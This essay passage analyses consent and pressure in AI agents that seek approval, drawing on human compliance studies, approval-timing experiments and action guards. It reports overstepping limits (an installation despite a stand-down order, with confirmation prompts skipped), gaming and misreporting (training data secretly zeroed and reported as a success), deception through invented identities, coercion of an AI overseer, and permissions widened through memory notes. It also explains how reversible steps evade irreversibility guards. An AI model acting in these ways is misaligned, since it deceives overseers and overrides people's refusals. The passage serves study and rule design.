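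*What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 23,000 ratings of exploitation from about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. People judged exploitation especially severe when the power came from an injustice, while bad luck had a much weaker effect. Philosophers and the public largely agreed.

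These results support Zimmerman's view that it matters how the weaker party became weak. However, they concern exploitation, which Zimmerman distinguished from coercion, and a deal can be exploitative without being invalid. The power of the person making the offer can also come from an injustice someone else committed. A seller who benefits from another person's theft is in a different position from one who stole the buyer's property to create a customer.

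A more direct experiment would tell participants that refusing is worth 3 to the woman and moving is worth 6, and vary only who ended her contract. It would then ask whether her yes gives the assistant permission to move the records. The table shows what each baseline predicts, assuming the contract would otherwise have continued.

| Who ended the contract | Stepwise | Never acted | Moralized |
|---|---|---|---|
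| The provider, by going bankrupt | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| An unrelated agent, without authority | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| The assistant, with full authority over her contracts | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| The assistant, without authority | Offer | Threat | Threat |

The third story would be especially informative because the never-acted and moralized baselines imply different answers about it. The second would test whether people object to any injustice behind the woman's need or only to one that the assistant committed. If people rejected her consent in the second story, none of these baselines would explain why.

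### Agreeing before the cost is known

Other experiments test how people respond when the person asking has first changed the circumstances. In the low-ball technique, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied in 1978, the requester gets someone to agree to something before revealing a drawback. In one experiment, students agreed to take part in a study before hearing that it began at seven in the morning. They were more likely to agree to the early start than students who were told the time at the outset.

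This technique changes a person's answer without making refusal worse. Suppose the assistant leaves the woman's contract alone and describes the new service so favourably that moving seems worth 11 to her. She agrees. Before moving anything, the assistant corrects the description, and moving is now worth only 6. She can still keep a contract worth 10, but she may go ahead because she has already said yes. Her outcome if she refuses is 10, the same as the starting-state, never-acted and stepwise baselines, so the request counts as an offer under all three.

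A consent rule could deal with low-balling by cancelling the first yes when the terms change and requiring the assistant to ask again. This might not remove all the pressure, because the person would still remember having agreed.

Defaults also affect choices without removing an option. People often keep whatever arrangement applies if they do nothing, even when changing it would be easy. The assistant could write that it will move the records on Friday unless she objects. Objecting would take one short message and would preserve her contract, so refusing is still worth almost 10. If she does not reply, she may have accepted the move or may not have read the message. A rule requiring a token of consent would not let the assistant treat her silence as approval.

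### How people answer an intrusive request

Even a plain request can be hard to refuse. For *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns invited students at an American university to a laboratory. In their first study, an experimenter in ordinary clothes asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". Another 100 only imagined receiving the same request from the same person.

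| | Share |
|---|---|
| Students who handed over their phones | 97.1% |
| Students who predicted that they would | 27.6% |
| Students who thought that a reasonable person would | 14.1% |

The experimenters recorded that 56 students complied without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked why the experimenter wanted the phone. If a student asked whether handing it over was compulsory, the experimenter replied that they could do the study either way. Students who received the request rated how free they felt to refuse at an average of 3.3 on a seven-point scale. Students who imagined it expected to feel freer, averaging 4.1.

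This pattern also appears outside laboratories. Sommers and Bohns cite Los Angeles police records from six months in 2006, when officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search and all but three agreed. Greco (2024) describes a later experiment in which 94.6% of participants complied with a search request. Even people who had just received the request underestimated how many others would comply, guessing 67% on average. People who only imagined the request guessed 44%.

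High compliance does not prove that these agreements were invalid. Some students may have trusted the experimenter or not minded a brief check, and an average of 3.3 does not suggest that they felt they had no choice. The experiments do show that outsiders are poor judges of how easy it is to refuse, which is a problem for courts and for anyone reviewing an assistant's log to decide whether its user could comfortably have said no.

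In a second study, Sommers and Bohns tested a common remedy by telling participants that they had the right to refuse. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make participants feel freer. Sommers and Bohns argue that people comply because refusing is socially difficult, not because they don't know they can refuse. Telling travellers that they can refuse a search, as the agents did in *Mendenhall*, may therefore change few answers. Information that gives people a reason to refuse may help more, as the full log did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

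None of these researchers first took away something the participants valued. A student who refused could keep the phone private and still take part, so the pressure came almost entirely from the request. It seems better to treat the awkwardness of refusing as a separate pressure that makes preparatory actions more effective, because counting it as part of the refusal outcome would make nearly every face-to-face request a slight threat. In the records example, a cumulative limit of 3 can leave refusing worth 7, which is still more than the 6 from moving. But if awkwardness effectively lowers the value of refusing to 5, she will say yes.

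## Tests and records of AI agents that ask for approval

An AI agent on a long task needs approval at some point, and its designers decide when it asks. In 2025 most agents asked late or not at all. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine of them and found that most finished the whole task before the user checked anything. Some could pause, but they did so because they were stuck without something like a password or payment details, not to ask whether the user was happy with the work so far.

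### Checking at the end or along the way

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three of these agents, and seven disliked confirming only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically went back to the start of the agent's history, looked for the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. They did not want to approve every step either, because then they might as well do the task themselves.

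The researchers treated the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Every check takes the user's time, but a late check leaves more steps to search and redo. If each step has a 0.9 probability of success, the chance that ten steps in a row are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so an agent left unchecked for ten steps has probably made a mistake. Their program works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checkpoints that minimise the expected time.

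They then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and cooked meals in a video game. Each person tried both arrangements. With checks along the way, a task took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when people confirmed only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. The saving depended heavily on where the mistake was:

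| When the agent made its mistake | Effect of intermediate checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| In the middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Early checks would also help against preparatory actions, because the woman with the records could object while her contract was still running. But in the study, a mistake is a step that the agent carried out wrongly, so an assistant that cancels her contract efficiently would not count as making one. The model also schedules fewer checks for more accurate agents, although they are at least as capable of leaving someone without a good alternative.

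The model counts only time spent, and it lets the agent go back and redo any step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some real errors are irreversible, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also treats all earlier steps as correct once a user has verified one step. This simplification is sensible for a shopping cart, where the user can see everything at a glance, but it would be risky in a consent rule because a trivial approval would count as approval of an earlier cancellation.

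### Screening one action at a time

Other systems check each action before the agent takes it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that does this with an "action guard". Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges each case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a similar gate, which blocks some actions, lets others through automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

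A guard like this would probably stop the assistant in the original records example, because cancelling the contract is a single irreversible act. But the assistant could end the contract without doing anything irreversible. Suppose the contract renews automatically on the first of the month, and the provider no longer offers the same terms to new customers.

| What the assistant does | Can it undo this at the time? | Result of screening for irreversibility |
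|---|---|---|
| Turns off automatic renewal | Yes | Allowed |
| Removes her saved card from the provider's site | Yes | Allowed |
| Moves the provider's reminders to a folder she rarely opens | Yes | Allowed |
| Does nothing on the first of the month | No | Not screened, because there is no action |
| Asks to move her records | Yes, since nothing has moved yet | She decides |

By the last row, the value to her of refusing has fallen from 10 to 3. Each act was reversible when the assistant took it, and the loss became permanent only when the renewal date passed. The guard asks her about the move only when she has no better option.

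This gap differs from the one that let seven small losses add up, because here even a guard with no tolerance for irreversible acts would let every act through. The guard could catch the first act if it predicted what would happen if the assistant then did nothing, as an inaction rollout does. The *Two-Dimensional Framework* notes that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and proposes nested limits on what an agent can reach or spend. Those limits would contain many accidents, but a spending cap would not detect a lapsed contract, because the lapse saves money.

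Magentic-UI has a second safeguard that suits this problem better. Before the agent acts, it shows the user an editable plan and waits for her to accept it. If the plan has to change, it asks for her approval again. If the plan included letting the contract lapse, the woman would see this while refusing was still worth 10. Mozannar and colleagues introduced this stage mainly to clear up ambiguous requests and draw on what users know, but it also means the user is asked before the assistant can do anything to change her answer.

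### One permission becomes a standing rule

People who get too many approval requests tend to tell the agent to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such an instruction when an agent can keep notes between sessions. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note.

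The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much riskier task. In one scenario, the agent was about to send a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. A language model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In every later task, the agent could have found a reason to stop by looking around or running a check.

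Without a note, two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, went ahead unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The chores all involved code, but the notes were as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding ones. The effect was usually smaller, though still large, when the user had asked only for speed and had never waived confirmation.

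The notes were part of the problem. A model compared 599 of them with the original instructions and rated 93% as broader, by about two levels on a five-level scale. For example, "No need to check with me", said during a clean-up, was recorded as a lasting preference not to be asked. But when the researchers supplied the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. So an agent can broaden a permission when it writes it down, and again when it reads it. The breadth of a note did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so auditing the notes would not be enough to find the dangerous ones.

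Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out harmful effects and tested mostly Anthropic's models, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents misuse permissions in ordinary work. They are still a reason for caution about any consent rule that depends on earlier authorisations. In the records example, one of the better baselines removes only the acts the woman had not authorised. Suppose she once told the assistant not to bother her about duplicate files, and it recorded this as "does not want to be asked before deletions or cancellations". The cancellation now looks authorised, the baseline falls to 3, and the request to move her records counts as an offer. This could happen even if the assistant had no plan to corner her. A record of her permissions would need to keep her own words and the task she was talking about, and someone other than the assistant should decide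 how far each permission extends.

### Pressure on an AI overseer

The agents in *The Memory Trap* mostly failed to ask. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did ask and had reason to expect a refusal. One AI agent submitted a request to another, which acted as its overseer and checked requests against a written policy. The requests concerned the handling of personal data, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a research report that had departed from its registered plan, and each gave the overseer grounds for rejection.

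The researchers told some of the requesting agents to persuade the overseer, some to deceive it and some to coerce it. They gave the coercing agents tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or raise the risk of financial or reputational harm to a named person in the scenario. The overseer learned of these consequences through system alerts. The table shows the pooled rise in approvals, in percentage points, compared with agents that had no such instruction.

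| Instruction to the requesting agent | All runs with this instruction | Only runs with a qualifying attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The two columns differ most for coercion because some agents refused to coerce the overseer. The 15-point figure covers only runs in which the agent tried coercion and followed its other instructions. These runs may not be comparable with the ordinary ones, and Smith and colleagues think the figure is too high. Using a method that avoids this selection, they estimated the effect of an attempt at roughly 6 to 10 points.

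All of these figures also include the effect of repeated asking. An ordinary run ended with the overseer's first decision. In a run with one of the three instructions, the agent could try again after a rejection, and the run ended when the overseer approved or each side had sent four messages. Some approvals may therefore be due more to persistence than to the method the agent was using.

It is also unclear whether the threats caused the approvals. In the messages that approved a request after a threat, overseers mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, but never as a reason for approving. The overseers may have accepted the arguments that came with the threats. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may instead have given them a respectable way to back down. Someone auditing a log of approvals and stated reasons could not tell which had happened.

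The experiment is closer to open threats than to the cancelled contract. In 65% of the coercion runs, the agent used its tools to impose a penalty. If the penalty stays in place whether or not the overseer approves, it can make approval the better choice only as a warning of more to come. Cancelling the woman's contract works without a warning because she can avoid part of the loss by moving to the new service. The overseer was also a model, with no storage contract or savings of its own, so the results are poor evidence of how people would respond. The researchers told the agents to apply pressure, so the results show what agents can do when instructed, but little about what they would choose to do.

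### Incidents in which nobody asked for pressure

A few recorded incidents suggest what agents do without such instructions. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

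The agent's deception changed only how the request appeared, by making it seem that several people supported it. The maintainer could still reject the code and keep the project exactly as it was, so a baseline test would find no threat. A consent rule would have to rely on its conditions about disclosure and honesty.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Some prompts also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI is not sure when or whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cautions against calling such agents rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incidents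 more seriously because agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these seem useful. On either view, AISI could permit an agent to attack AISI's test network but could not consent on the maintainer's behalf.

In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) use system logs to reconstruct an incident at a university laboratory in which deception played little part. An agent that ran the laboratory's daily operations had recommended installing a software tool. A second agent, responsible for oversight, objected, and the lead researcher agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

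Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the same tool and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a real problem. The researcher said "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once. Over the next few minutes it installed 107 components, overwrote the list of the system's existing skills and tried to run a command that required administrator rights. When an installer prompted for confirmation, the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped the prompt. It stopped when the researcher told it to.

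This is mainly disobedience, since the order to stand down still applied. Cuadros and Maiga add that the agent had conflicting instructions to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking, and that "continué" was ambiguous in context. But one unclear word is weak evidence of consent to a step the researcher had already decided against. The agent also labeled the word as approval itself and left him no time to correct it.

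An agent that disobeys a refusal can change the circumstances before it asks again. If the agent had finished installing the tool and then asked whether to keep it, the researcher would have faced a different choice from the one he had made that morning. Saying no would have meant removing 107 components and repairing the skill list. He would also have needed to know about the damage. The oversight agent found one unauthorised package after about 18 hours, but the rest was found only in a detailed review days later. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that the system enforce a refusal as a lasting restriction, because an agent can acknowledge a message and then override it.

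*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident that comes closest to rearranging someone's options. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. He had first been able to refuse without harm to himself, but standing by the refusal now meant that the article would stay up. If the agent had politely resubmitted the code the next day, the stepwise baseline would have included the damage to his reputation, and the new request would have counted as an offer.

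It is still not a pure case, because the agent acted openly and after a refusal, whereas the assistant in the records example changes the woman's options before she hears the question. The pressure also depends on what the agent would do next. If the article would stay online whatever he decided, he would gain little by reversing his decision, unless he expected a correction or feared another attack.

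Lynch and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent objected to a planned training run at an AI company and the project's leader overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In the trial the researchers describe most fully, it replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully. Most of the other models also interfered without permission in some trials, but they told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates do not predict how agents behave in ordinary use.

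Different parts of a consent rule would have caught these cases:

| Case | Require a clear yes before acting | Forbid deception | Keep refusal as good as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identities | No, because the agent did seek a yes | Yes | No |
| Installation after a stand-down | Yes | Probably not | No, because the agent put no real choice to him |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | No | Only if the article was deceptive | Yes |
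| Training run altered in secret | Yes | Yes | No, because the agent did not ask |

An assistant that cancelled a contract within its authority, told the truth about it and then waited for a clear yes would show up only in the last column. Among these cases, only the attack on the maintainer needs that column, so they give little evidence of how often agents rearrange people's options. Such rearranging would also be harder to notice than a forged identity or a disobeyed order, because an investigator who saw a lapsed contract followed by a polite request might find nothing to report.

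### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's constitution*, released in January 2026, Anthropic relies mainly on the model's judgement and keeps firm rules for a few especially serious cases. It reasons that rules make violations easier to identify and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour, but often fail to anticipate new situations. The model will therefore probably have to judge whether to ask before an irreversible step as ordinary as ending a storage contract.

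Lynch and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's constitution about "not attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", meaning Anthropic and the people the model works for. The line plainly covers an assistant that falsely says a contract has been cancelled. It less clearly covers one that actually cancels the contract and admits it, though a model with good judgement might well read "manipulate" broadly enough to include that.

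Anthropic also wants its models to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. This applies most directly to preparation that would make an AI system hard to correct or switch off. If the assistant arranged the woman's affairs so that she could not manage a week without it, she would still be formally free to stop it but would have little practical ability to do so. Her choice of storage provider has much less to do with oversight.

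OpenAI's *Model Spec* has dealt more directly with side effects and questions. An earlier version (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This suits an agent that does not know what someone wants, but the assistant in the records example already knows that the woman wants to keep her old service, so it has nothing to clarify.

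OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases. One such case would be an assistant that uses its full authority to cancel a contract, and then politely asks for consent in the circumstances it has changed.

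OpenAI has added two principles that concern approval to its Model Spec, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). One covers cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model, and the other covers using memories of past conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes guidance on how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The experiments by Liang and colleagues show why using memories this way needs care, since a remembered preference for fewer interruptions can easily be mistaken for permission.

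The new values come closer to covering preparation than a ban on deception does. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. This is close to the test that the US Supreme Court rejected for police in *Kentucky v. King*. OpenAI also wants models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which cancelling the old service weakens and improving the new one supports. But a model only has to weigh these two values, and neither sets a baseline.
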